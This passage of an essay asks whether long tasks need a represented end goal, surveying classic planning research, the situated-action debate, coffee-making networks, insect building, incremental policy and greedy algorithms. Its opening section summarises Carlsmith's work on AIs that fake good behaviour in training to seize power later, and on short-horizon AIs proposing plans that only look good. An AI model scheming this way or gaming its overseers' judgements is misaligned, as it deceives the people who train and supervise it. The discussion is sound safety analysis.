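In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. He thinks that training AIs to pursue long-term goals makes this more likely, but that much of the research that would make AI safer doesn't require such training. Models can write papers, run short experiments and look for bugs while people check the work over short periods.

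The difficult case is a task that is long-term and beyond human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares think that preventing disaster may require such a task, and Yudkowsky's favoured example is building controllable nanotechnology. Carlsmith replies with a toy example. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan and then, as circumstances change, each next step. It cares only about the reward it gets for its latest proposal, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the rewards. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that actually lead to the billion dollars.

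The result is long-term and beyond the person's own ability, although the AI wants only its next reward. However, the AI has to work out where each step leads rather than choose steps locally, so the end goal shapes its reasoning. Carlsmith's example is therefore good evidence that an agent can look far ahead without caring about the far future, but it doesn't support the idea that an agent can manage without looking ahead.

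This approach depends on whether people can recognise good steps. A mathematician can check a proof they couldn't have found, but people may need years to tell whether a business strategy is good. Carlsmith notes that if people judge badly, the AI will learn to offer plans that look good but don't work, which is a milder failure than plans for a takeover. He also accepts other grounds for pessimism. Developers may be unable to give an AI only short-term goals, others could easily turn such an AI into a dangerous long-term planner, and companies that train directly for long-term results may get better performance.

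In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that safe and useful AIs need not be long-term consequentialists. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks these motives should apply to their actions, not to distant results. Such an AI would judge each action by whether it follows instructions, without trying to maximise instruction-following over time. It would therefore accept being switched off, even though this would stop it from following any more instructions.

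Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue results tenaciously over years. These AIs would do so because they were instructed to, and another copy with other instructions would pursue something else. There is also little commercial demand for an AI that cares about the next billion years. However, an AI told to make money without breaking the law faces the difficulty Byrnes raised, that a search finds whatever the rules fail to forbid. Carlsmith regards this as a real problem. He answers that the AI's reluctance must be strong enough to hold, which is more a hope about training than a description of current methods.

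### Where the two cases part

Both sides accept that something must respond to surprises during a long task, and the moderate view accepts that the end goal is written down somewhere. They disagree on questions like these, which evidence could help to answer:

- Does the present situation usually reveal a good next step? Some problems punish anyone who takes the most attractive step, and researchers can study how common they are in real projects.
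- Do mistakes pile up faster than feedback removes them? If success falls steeply as the same kind of work gets longer, choosing good steps is not enough.
- When a model answers "what next?", does it work out where the step leads? Researchers can look for predicted outcomes in its activations, alter them and see whether its choice changes.
- Do separate written plans and goals improve results, or does a simple loop do as well? Running the same model in both kinds of scaffold would show how much the scaffold contributes.
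- Does an agent's aim change completely when its instructions change? An experimenter can swap X for Y halfway through a long task and look for remaining effort toward X.
- Does skill at long tasks come from a general ability to overcome obstacles? *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with success on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. More capable models do better at most things, though, so the link would mean more if it held among models of similar overall ability.
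- Can people recognise good steps in work that they couldn't do themselves? Supervisors could rate each step of a more capable system, and researchers could compare the ratings with how the projects turned out.
- Can imitation produce results that no person has demonstrated? The best evidence would come from comparing discoveries by models trained mostly on human examples with discoveries by models that also learned from rewards or ran a search.

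## The earlier dispute over plans in AI and cognitive science

The question of whether well-chosen next steps are enough to complete a long task is older than language models. In the 1980s and early 1990s, anthropologists, psychologists and robot builders argued over whether people and machines act by making plans and carrying them out. Several of them built working programs to support their side.

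### Plans as programs

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram gave the planning view its classic form in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They defined a plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order in which it performs a sequence of operations, and compared plans to computer programs. Their basic unit was a loop. For example, a carpenter checks whether a nail sticks up, hits it if it does, and repeats this until the head is flush. Larger loops contain smaller ones, as hammering contains lifting the hammer and striking.

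Like the date-library migration, the nail loop has its end goal in the test and involves no prediction. The book therefore left room for quite different theories of action. Philip Agre, a computer scientist who became a critic of the planning view, noted that some later researchers tried to combine two approaches the book introduced, while many others dropped the idea of a plan altogether.

AI researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Its planner was a program called STRIPS, which Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970) before the program was finished. STRIPS represents the world as a list of statements, such as "the robot is at location a." Each kind of action has an *operator* with three parts. The preconditions are statements that must be true before the robot can act, the delete list contains statements that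 may no longer be true afterwards, and the add list contains statements that the action makes true.

The operator push(u, x, y), which pushes object u from x to y, requires the object and the robot to be at x. It deletes the statements that they are at x and adds statements that they are at y. The operator goto(x, y) does the same for the robot alone. In Nilsson and Fikes's example, the robot starts at a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c.

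STRIPS compares the present list with the goal and looks for an operator whose additions would reduce the difference. Pushing C away would help, but the robot has to be at c to do it, so getting there becomes a subgoal. STRIPS then adds the push and leaves its destination blank. When it turns to B, it finds that the robot has to be at b, and it fills in the blank accordingly. The plan has three steps:

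1. goto(a, c) deletes "robot at a" and adds "robot at c."
2. push(C, c, b) deletes "C at c" and "robot at c," and adds "C at b" and "robot at b."
3. push(B, b, k) deletes "B at b" and "robot at b," and adds "B at k" and "robot at k."

Any destination would get C out of the way, but only b leaves the robot next to B. A robot that chose its second step without considering the third would have no reason to prefer b and would probably need an extra walk.

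Nilsson and Fikes assumed that any statement an operator doesn't mention stays true. Cordell Green's earlier system had needed a separate rule for each fact that an action left unchanged, such as the positions of boxes when the robot walked. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the plan. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) then had the system generalise a successful plan and save it, so that later plans could include the whole sequence as a single "macro action", an early form of amortised planning.

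Robots in this tradition sensed their surroundings, built a model, made a plan and then acted. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a history by a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes two problems with this approach. The world could change while the robot was planning, and if one step had an unexpected result, the robot would carry out the remaining steps in a situation they didn't fit. Roboticists called the outcome "running researcher syndrome" because somebody had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop. Gat's earlier paper, *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, summarizes the first problem: "Elevator doors and oncoming trucks wait for no theorem prover." Planners also had trouble with subgoals that interfere with one another, as in a puzzle called the Sussman anomaly.

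### Suchman and the photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged the planning view by watching people use a complicated photocopier. She worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where the company was trying out a computerised help system on the machine. The system matched the user's goal, such as making two-sided copies of a bound document, to a stored plan and displayed an instruction for each step. Suchman filmed newcomers, including research scientists, trying to follow the instructions.

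The machine could register only a few events, such as a pressed button or a raised cover. If the users did the wrong thing but triggered the expected event, the machine went on to the next instruction and they assumed that nothing was wrong. If the machine repeated an instruction because the job required the same step again, they often thought they had made a mistake. A person standing beside them would have noticed the confusion at once.

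Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) concludes that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. People use them to prepare and, afterwards, to explain what they did. For example, a canoeist may plan a course before running a set of rapids. In the water, the canoeist will "effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill, though the plan may have put the canoe in a good place to start.

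The photocopier study is good evidence that a stored plan cannot replace perceiving what is going on. It is much weaker evidence against a represented end goal. The newcomers lost track of the procedure, but they kept trying because they wanted copies.

### Pengi and Brooks's robots

In *Pengi* (1987), Agre and David Chapman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the arcade game Pengo to try to show that a program could act sensibly without a plan. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. The maze changes as the blocks slide, and the player has little time to think.

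Pengi chose each move by looking at the screen for things defined by their relation to the penguin, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I'm pushing." Rules connected what it found to actions, for example "when you are being chased, run away," and other rules settled conflicts. When a bee gave up the chase, another rule took over. Pengi never stored a list of future moves, but its play looked planned. Agre and Chapman argued that everyday life is mostly like this, with people continually deciding what to do now. Chapman later wrote a program that stacked lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake," a puzzle that seems to call for planning. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, he also defended Pengi against a critic of universal plans, which specify in advance an action for every possible situation.

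Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar argument with robots that moved around real offices. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of parallel layers, each connecting perception directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. Every second, its sonar produced a map of nearby objects. One component stopped the robot if something was dead ahead, while others added up the sonar readings as if each object were pushing the robot away, and turned it in the direction of the combined push. A second layer made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The wiring determined which layer took control. A higher layer could replace or block signals in a lower one, but a lower component that was already avoiding an obstacle could ignore the higher layer.

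Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A stored map can become wrong when somebody moves a chair, but a robot that looks again will find the chair's current position. Readers often took this to mean that robots need no representation at all, and Jordanous's retrospective on the paper, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), quotes Brooks complaining about such criticism. The robots had no overall purpose written down anywhere, though. Brooks had decided that exploring was worth doing and built it into the third layer, much as Agre and Chapman had put their knowledge of how to win into Pengi's rules.

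These robots moved much faster than the planning robots of the time. The most ambitious was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed to collect soda cans from an office. According to Gat, there is no record that Herbert ever completed the whole task without a fault, and by 1998 no other robot of this design had matched it. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whose criticism Gat quotes, tried to coordinate behaviours by having each respond to changes the others had made in the world. They found that very similar situations could call for different actions, depending on the context. For example, a robot standing by a table with an empty gripper may have just delivered a can or be about to pick one up. A language model that copies people without knowing their goals has the same difficulty, and the remedy in both cases is a record of the task or of what has already happened.

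### Kirsh on where the surroundings run out

Brooks had suggested that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and hoped to build up from insect-like robots toward human abilities. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh examined that ambition, and accepted much of it, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991). He used the jigsaw puzzle as an example of a task in which the situation determines what the player should do. A piece either fits or it doesn't, and if the player can't tell by looking, trying it in the gap will show which detail matters. Correct placements never interfere with each other, so the player needs no lookahead, even with a thousand pieces.

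Kirsh concluded that control by the situation has a real chance of success only if the agent can perceive enough cues and the cues pick out actions with "no irreversibly bad downstream effects." Whatever its length, the migration is like a jigsaw if its failures are independent, because running the tests checks each repair the way trying a piece in the gap checks its fit. The comparison fails if a repair that passes its own test makes a later repair impossible.

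Kirsh listed activities that depend on more than what an agent can perceive at the time. Dealing with other people often requires predicting what they will do, and taking precautions requires thinking about dangers not yet visible. To follow a new recipe or take advice, a person has to translate a general description into their own situation. Some everyday jobs involve solving a problem first, such as working out how much paper a parcel needs or how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot. Creative activities, including much of language, aren't responses to the surroundings.

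Making tea combines the two kinds of control. Perception alone can guide pouring and stirring, but someone has to work out how many cups and biscuits the guests need, and arrange them so that the tray stays stable on the way to the parlour. Kirsh thought people spend most of their lives making choices like these, which local cues narrow down but don't determine. He had no measurements to support this estimate, and Brooks had none to support his figure of 97%.

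### Vera and Simon's reply

Herbert Simon had helped to found AI on the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. Vera and Simon (1993) argued in *Situated Action* that the new systems differed from the old ones much less than their builders claimed.

Vera and Simon's first complaint was about the word "plan." Suchman's canoeist abandons a fixed sequence of moves, but Vera and Simon defined a plan as a strategy that determines each action from current information. A good plan for the rapids, they said, includes ways to recover when the canoe drifts off course. By this definition a plan is very close to a policy, and Pengi's rules are a plan too. This removes much of the disagreement, but mainly because their definition is broader than the one Agre and Chapman had attacked.

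Vera and Simon also defined "symbol" broadly, as any pattern that a system can tell apart from others and use to stand for something. Under this definition, a sonar reading that becomes a number and triggers a halt is a symbol, so they counted Brooks's robots as "orthodox symbol systems." Agre and Chapman had denied that Pengi used symbols in the traditional sense, because "the bee that is chasing me" could refer to a different bee every few seconds. Vera and Simon replied that by this reasoning ordinary words like "this" and "she" would not be symbols either.

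Their best evidence was two programs for the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a pile of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The first program breaks the job into subgoals, such as "move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg," and keeps a list of those it hasn't yet achieved. It can produce the whole solution without looking at the puzzle, but it can't recover if somebody else moves a disk.

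The second program keeps no such list and works out each move from the current positions of the disks. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the target peg. If that disk can't move there, the program finds the largest disk in the way and checks whether it can move to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a legal move. With three disks, the middle disk blocks the largest and the smallest blocks the middle one, so the smallest moves first. The program solves the three-disk puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible, and it can resume from any position after an interruption.

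This program has no plan and never predicts the consequences of a move, but it needs a represented end goal because its rules refer to the target peg. It works only because its designers already knew that the largest disk has to go first. Vera and Simon reported that people new to the puzzle often use a version of this strategy, and with practice tend to shift to planning moves of whole piles.

*Cognitive Science* published several replies in the same issue, including Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Clancey (1993), in a reply also titled *Situated Action*, objected that Vera and Simon had made a category error. Clancey argued that symbols on paper and in programs are descriptions that a person has written and can interpret, while representations in the brain are neither fixed forms nor written in any language. A later commentary, *Situated cognition*, accepts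 that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the claims but argues that they missed an important reading of the case against them.

Clancey's objection is reasonable, because a symbolic program that behaves like a person solving a puzzle doesn't establish that people use the same method. But it matters more for theories of the brain than for the question of end goals, because a goal could guide a person's steps whether or not the brain stores it as anything like a written symbol.

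### A planner above a reactive controller

While the theorists argued, roboticists combined the two approaches. An early step was Tooth, a small robot from 1989 with about 4,000 bytes of memory. Over dozens of trials, it reliably found foam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Its higher layers gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding them. Tooth pursued an end goal, but the goal was part of its program, so nobody could give it a different task without rewriting the program.

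By the early 1990s, at least three groups had independently arrived at much the same solution, with three layers that run at the same time. Gat calls them the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The controller connects sensors to motors in fast loops that produce behaviors such as following a wall. The sequencer chooses which loop to run, keeps a record of what has happened and handles failures, but does no search. The deliberator does slower computations, such as finding a route, while the other two keep the robot moving.

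Gat explains the division by what each layer stores. A controller that stores almost nothing can't be misled by outdated information. But sensors miss things. Sonar, for example, can fail to detect a smooth wall when the sound bounces away at an angle, so a robot does better if it remembers that the wall was there a moment ago. The sequencer therefore keeps a memory of the past, and only the deliberator makes predictions about the future. The groups differed on which layer was in control. In one design the deliberator gave the sequencer plans to carry out, while in Gat's the sequencer determined when to call the deliberator.

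A robot called Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, illustrates how tasks differ in the planning they need. In one event it had to escape from a furnished room through one of three possible doors and reach a finish line. Alfred wandered for a minute to work out where it was, then tried each door until one let it out. It did no planning and came second. In the other event it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map but didn't know its starting point, so it followed a wall and recorded its turns until the pattern matched only one place on the map. Its deliberator did the matching and planned the routes. The planner was simple, since the maze was small enough for it to try every possibility. People had to tell Alfred when it was near the pot, because it couldn't detect one, but it was the only robot to complete the event.

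Layered control is now textbook material. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a section of an AI textbook, points out that people react in fractions of a second and also plan decades ahead. Gat concluded that the field had wasted much effort on two extreme positions. Planning turned out to be insufficient for intelligent behaviour, but that didn't make it unnecessary.

### How far the result carries

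The dispute established that an agent can do without plans where its surroundings signal the next step. When those signals are missing, it makes errors. Vera and Simon describe a study by Jill Larkin of people making coffee, in which 70 of 100 errors happened because they could not see something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

People can also create the signals. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) studied how agents simplify their later activity by maintaining conventions. A cook who always puts dirty pans in the sink never has to remember which ones need washing. The files already converted in the migration help in the same way, so long tasks may become more like jigsaws as the work goes on, if the earlier steps were orderly.

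Imitation was also tested early, in a version of Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University. A neural network learned to steer the van by matching camera images to a human driver's movements. It followed roads well, but its developers reported that the networks couldn't choose to turn left to reach a destination. The correct turn at a junction depends on where the van is going, so the van needed a map and a separate module that took over at such points.

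Some arguments against planning apply less to today's software agents than they did to robots. Gat observed that a controller could contain a planner if the planner were fast enough or the world changed slowly enough. A robot has to act before the elevator closes, but a failing test doesn't change while a model thinks. Software agents therefore have time for far more lookahead than Brooks's robots did, though they may not need it.

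The main question the dispute left open was how far a learned policy could go. People had written Pengi's rules and wired Brooks's layers by hand, and Vera and Simon thought learning was the real challenge in building such systems. No system had yet learned what to do next from the records of millions of people. Language models now take advice, follow unfamiliar recipes and write prose, all of which Kirsh thought an agent controlled by its situation could not do. Kirsh could reply that such a model must have concepts, but an agent could use concepts to understand its situation and still choose only one step at a time.

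## Long sequences of action in people, insects and organisations

Outside AI, several kinds of long work may well be done without a stored end goal. People make coffee while thinking about something else, insects build nests that none of them designed, and governments keep up policies for decades although their supporters never agreed on a purpose. Researchers have explained all three by saying that the present situation triggers the next step.

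### A network that makes coffee and tea

In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out that a habit can't be a simple chain in which each action triggers the next, because the same action belongs to many routines and can be followed by different actions. After stirring a drink, a person may reach for the cream or start drinking. Lashley concluded that people must also represent the wider sequence. Later psychologists mostly modelled this as a hierarchy, in which a unit for making coffee activates a unit for adding sugar, which activates a unit for lifting the spoon.

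Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built a neural network that had no such hierarchy. It worked on a simulated table. At each step, it received the features of the object it was looking at and of the object it was holding, and it picked one of 19 actions, such as "pour," "stir" or "look at the spoon." Between input and output it had 50 hidden units, whose activity depended partly on their own activity one step earlier:

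h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the activity of the hidden units, W and U are connection strengths, and σ turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1. The term h_{t−1} is the network's only memory.

The network learned by imitating four versions of a 37-step coffee routine, with sugar added before or after cream and from a packet or a bowl, and two versions of a 20-step tea routine. At each step, a learning procedure compared the network's action with the demonstrated one and slightly adjusted the connections. Another 267 single-step examples taught it which actions were possible with which objects. After 20,000 passes through these examples, Botvinick and Plaut let it act alone. An input unit could signal "coffee" or "tea," but only on the first step.

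The network made no errors in 300 runs. Without an instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, depending on the random activity its hidden units started with. The result doesn't depend on one set of starting connections, since *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that 12 rebuilt copies, each trained from a different set, also learned all six sequences.

Adding sugar from a packet looks the same in both routines and takes the same actions, so the network had to keep track of which drink it was making. Its hidden activity followed nearly the same path in both cases, and the slight difference determined whether the network turned to the cream carton or put down the spoon once the sugar was in. Sweetened coffee looks the same as unsweetened coffee, so the hidden activity also recorded whether the network had already added sugar. A second network used the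 same method to play a waiter with three regular customers, one who took no sugar, one who took one spoonful and one who took two.

Botvinick and Plaut then added a little random noise to the hidden activity to simulate distraction, and the network began to make the slips people make. It usually performed a whole subtask correctly but at the wrong time, adding sugar twice, leaving it out or putting cream in the tea. The odds of putting cream in the tea rose with the proportion of coffee-making in training, from 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee to 0.15 when coffee was five times as common as tea.

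Most slips happened at the switch from one subtask to the next, but the network's hidden activity had often started to drift several steps earlier. Its records of "sugar added" and "sugar not added" were most alike halfway through a subtask, so noise did the most damage there. This led to the surprising prediction that an interruption in the middle of a subtask should cause more mistakes than one just before the next decision. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by repeatedly interrupting people who were making coffee.

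The hidden activity therefore encodes which routine is under way and how far it has got, and it influences every step. But it need not encode the result, a finished cup of coffee. The network stops because it has learned to sip until the cup looks empty. Botvinick and Plaut didn't deny that people sometimes have explicit goals. They thought planning would require an extra component that forecasts the results of actions, but claimed that routine behaviour can do without either explicit goals or this component.

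### Cooper and Shallice's objection

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had published a rival model of coffee-making in 2000. It is a hierarchy of units, and goals control how activity passes from one level to the next. A unit such as "add sugar" stays active until its goals are met, and different methods can serve the same goal. Botvinick and Plaut objected that the designers had put the hierarchy in by hand and had assumed that the model could tell when a goal was met. The model also didn't repeat a whole subtask after an intervening one, as distracted people do, unless its designers added a special mechanism.

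Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with arguments and simulations, and concluded that goals have a causal role even in routine behaviour. They were mainly concerned with flexibility, since people change the order of steps, substitute one method for another and stop once they have the result. If someone else has already sweetened the coffee, a system whose goal is sweet coffee can check for this and skip the step, while a network that has only learned a sequence has no basis for skipping it. The coffee network could use either a sugar packet or a sugar bowl, but only because its demonstrations included both.

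Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, answered that their critics had mistaken details of one implementation for limits of the theory and had underestimated what recurrent networks can compute. They had already noted that such networks can sometimes swap equivalent subtasks to produce sequences that were not in their training data. But they agreed with their critics that people have two interacting systems, one for habits and one for goals. This substantial concession limits the network to the habit system. The exchange ended with a rejoinder by Cooper and Shallice (2006), *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*.

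Later models combined the two approaches. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013), in *The Goal Circuit Model*, gave a network like Botvinick and Plaut's an extra input for its current goals. They compare the habit system to a horse that can find its own way home along a familiar road, and the goal system to a rider who has to choose at an unfamiliar crossing. In their model, the habit system gradually becomes able to act alone, but goals can still redirect it. This matches everyday experience better than either of the earlier models. It also means that the coffee network is good evidence about familiar routines lasting a few minutes, but weak evidence about long work in which something unexpected happens.

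### Nests and the robots that copy them

An insect colony can finish a nest that outlasts many of its builders. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word *stigmergy*, from Greek words for "mark" and "work," to describe how termites coordinate through the traces of earlier work. A termite drops a pellet of soil mixed with saliva, and the smell makes other termites more likely to drop theirs nearby. Pillars grow wherever several pellets happen to land together. In Jean-Louis Deneubourg's 1977 mathematical model of this process, pillars don't form if there are too few termites, because the smell fades before the next pellet arrives.

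Some wasps respond to shape instead. In the 1970s Andrew Smith studied an Australian mud wasp that builds a funnel over its burrow entrance in fixed stages. Each finished stage is the cue for the next. When Smith made a hole in a completed funnel, the wasp treated it as a new burrow entrance and built a second funnel on top of the first. Like Fabre's digger wasp, it responded to the cue even when the result was useless.

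In *Coordination in Distributed Building* (1995), Guy Theraulaz and Eric Bonabeau investigated which rules of this kind produce an orderly nest. They simulated agents that move at random through a three-dimensional grid and sense only the cells around them. Each agent has a table of certain arrangements of neighbouring bricks and the type of brick to add in response to each. The agents have no plan or memory and don't communicate.

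A cell in a cubic grid has 26 neighbours. If each can be empty or hold one of two types of brick, there are 3²⁶ possible arrangements, about 2.5 trillion, and an enormous number of possible tables. Most tables produce shapeless heaps, but a few produce structures that look like real wasp nests, with stacked floors and outer walls. Theraulaz and Bonabeau found that in the successful tables, the arrangements that trigger one stage of building don't occur during another. If the edge of a half-built floor looks the same as the place where a wall should start, some agents will start the wall too early. Smith's wasp made the same kind of mistake when a hole in the funnel looked like the start of the job.

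Stigmergy is a real case of long construction in which no builder represents the finished nest. But the tables of building rules that work are rare. Natural selection found them for real wasps over many generations, as colonies with poor rules left fewer descendants, and the researchers found them for the simulations.

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014), by Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal, describes small robots that carry bricks, climb on what they have already built and sense only their immediate surroundings. No robot has information about what the others are doing or how much of the building is finished. A person specifies the structure, and a program generates rules that guarantee the robots will complete it. The researchers demonstrated the method with three physical robots.

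The program has to plan ahead because the robots can't. A robot can climb only one brick at a time, and it can't push a brick into a gap between two others. A robot that filled the nearest empty place could create a wall too high to climb or a gap that no robot could fill. The program prevents this by choosing a one-way path over the site and instructing the robots to add a brick only when the heights of the neighbouring places on the path allow it. This is an unusually clear case of amortised planning, because one program does all the lookahead before the first brick is laid. The robots' instructions still encode the finished shape, since they determine where the stacks must stop. So the robots are good evidence that many simple agents can build without lookahead of their own, but not that the system as a whole can work without an end goal.

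### Policy by small steps

A government has no equivalent of the robots' program. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared two ways an official might make policy on inflation. With the "root" method, the official would list and rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings, then compare all possible policies by how well they served these values. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem, because people lack the information, the time and a settled ranking of values.

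With the "branch" method, an official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, picks one, sees what happens and repeats the process. Lindblom called this "successive limited comparisons." It doesn't require officials to agree on an end. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the United States supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions.

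Budgets fit this description fairly well. Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky (1966) studied 56 non-defence agencies of the US government and found that simple rules accounted for most of their budgets from 1947 to 1963. The simplest says that an agency requests about a fixed percentage of what it received the year before:

request_t = β × appropriation_{t−1} + error

If Congress grants these requests in full and β is 1.05, the budget doubles in about 14 years, even if nobody ever decides to double it. Later research on US budgets by Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and James True found many tiny changes but also more very large ones than a bell curve would predict, so small steps don't fully explain how budgets change.

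Critics thought Lindblom was presenting inertia as a virtue. Yehezkel Dror (1964) argued that the method works only if present policies are roughly satisfactory and if neither the problems nor the available means change much. Amitai Etzioni (1967) added that small decisions usually follow from a few fundamental ones, such as the decision to go to war, and that without these a government may act without direction or end up where it started. He proposed a mixed method in which officials first survey many options roughly and then examine a few in detail. Paul Schulman (1975) used the American space programme as a counterexample, because landing people on the moon needed a large commitment from the start, and a small part of the programme would have achieved little.

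Lindblom admitted in 1959 that his method could overlook excellent policies that earlier steps didn't suggest. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he replied that a fast series of small changes can transform a country sooner than rare attempts at large ones. He is probably right about speed, but this doesn't answer Schulman, who argued that some results are worth little until they are complete. Incremental policy also has no finished state. It is good evidence that an organisation can keep working for decades without a shared end goal, but not that it can achieve a particular result that way.

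### What these cases have in common

The coffee network, the insects and the robots all depend on a recurring task or on rules worked out for that particular task. A wasp lineage has built the same kind of nest many thousands of times. When a task is new, no rules have yet been fitted to it, which is why Dror's conditions are so restrictive and why Cooper and Shallice wanted to include goals.

Nest-building and budgeting also depend on progress that the worker can perceive. The wasp responds to the half-built nest, and officials start from last year's budget. The coffee network had to keep its own record of whether it had added sugar, because the cup didn't show this, and noise corrupted that record, among other things.

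Finally, the actions were fitted to the task before the work began, by natural selection for the wasps, by demonstrations for the coffee network and by a program for the robots. Policy-making has only a weaker substitute, the interest groups that complain when a change hurts them, and its result is also the least definite. The date-library migration has all these features, since programmers have done many similar migrations, the tests show progress, and the model learned from earlier work. A project to invent something that nobody has yet described may have none of them.

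## When taking the best-looking next step provably fails

For a small, fully specified problem, we can prove whether taking the best-looking step each time will succeed. Suppose a cashier has plenty of coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and has to pay out 6 with as few coins as possible. A greedy cashier always takes the largest coin that fits, because it reduces the remaining amount most. The cashier therefore pays a 4 and two 1s, which is three coins, when two 3s would have been enough.

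Greedy choice can do much worse with other coins. With coins worth 1, 100 and 101 and a debt of 200, it pays out a 101 and ninety-nine 1s, when two 100s would do. With the common American coins, worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, the same rule always finds the fewest coins, so experience with American money alone wouldn't reveal that it can fail.

### Scores that leave out the future

A greedy agent can lose an arbitrarily large reward with only two decisions in a row. In this example, the agent chooses between A and B, then chooses again. A gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. B gives nothing immediately, but one of the options after it gives M, which can be any number. The greedy agent takes A and ends with 1, while the best route ends with M. Looking two steps ahead solves this tree, but adding a layer without rewards before M defeats two-step lookahead, and adding more layers defeats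 lookahead of any fixed depth.

The migration to a new date library could contain such a choice. A wrapper that imitates the old library might make 600 failing tests pass in an afternoon, while properly converting a shared file might not fix any of them for two days. If the wrapper makes every later repair slower, choosing it is like taking A.

In both examples the score counts what a step brings now and omits what it makes possible later. Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, worked out how to include the missing part. Let V\*(s) be the most reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s onward. Then:

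V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is below 1 (0.9 in the earlier grid example).

An agent that always picks an action with the highest value in the brackets is acting both greedily and optimally. To prove this when each action has only one possible result, let r₀ be the agent's first reward and s₁ the next state, so that V\*(s₀) = r₀ + γV\*(s₁). The same equation holds at s₁, so V\*(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V\*(s₂). After n steps the remaining term is γⁿV\*(sₙ), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The agent's discounted rewards therefore add up to V\*(s₀), the highest total possible.

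The cashier can do the same with a table of the fewest coins needed for each smaller debt. Paying a 4 leaves 2, which needs two more coins. Paying a 1 leaves 5, which also needs two. Paying a 3 leaves 3, which needs only one more, so the best first coin is the 3.

The best action in Bellman's equation depends only on the current state. So every standard decision problem, with finitely many states and actions, fixed rules and a state the agent can see in full, has an optimal policy that chooses each action from the current state alone, without a plan or memory. This also holds when there is a deadline, as long as the state includes the time left.

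The coin and tree examples are therefore evidence against scores that omit the future, but not against acting one step at a time. In principle, an agent could do as well as any planner by reading the half-migrated program and its test results, making the best possible edit, forgetting everything, and repeating the process. But the theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Someone still has to compute or learn the scores, which depend on the goal. If the company decides to keep the old library after all, nearly all of them change.

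### Where the obvious step is safe

For some problems, choosing each step by a simple score is enough. Suppose a company wants to link its offices by cable as cheaply as possible. If it keeps laying the cheapest cable that doesn't close a loop, it will end up with the cheapest network that connects all the offices.

The loop-free sets of cables form a matroid, a collection of allowed sets with two properties. Removing items from an allowed set always leaves an allowed set. And if one allowed set has fewer items than another, you can add some item from the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set. Richard Rado proved in 1957 that greedy choice finds the most valuable allowed set in any matroid. Jack Edmonds later proved that if a collection has the first property but lacks the second, greedy choice fails for some assignment of values to the items.

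Budgets usually lack the second property. Suppose a team has ten days and can do either one job that takes all ten and is worth 10, or two jobs that take five days each and are worth 9 each. Greedy choice takes the big job and earns 10, when the two small jobs would have earned 18. The big job alone is a smaller set than the two small jobs, but neither small job can be added to it because no days are left. In a matroid, an early greedy choice never rules out the best total.

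In another class of problems, greedy choice falls short of the best result, but not by much. Suppose a team can run only two of three tests on a 12-line program. Test A covers lines 1 to 6, test B covers lines 7 to 12, and test C covers lines 4 to 10. The greedy choice is C, which covers seven lines, followed by A, which adds three, for a total of ten. A and B together cover all twelve.

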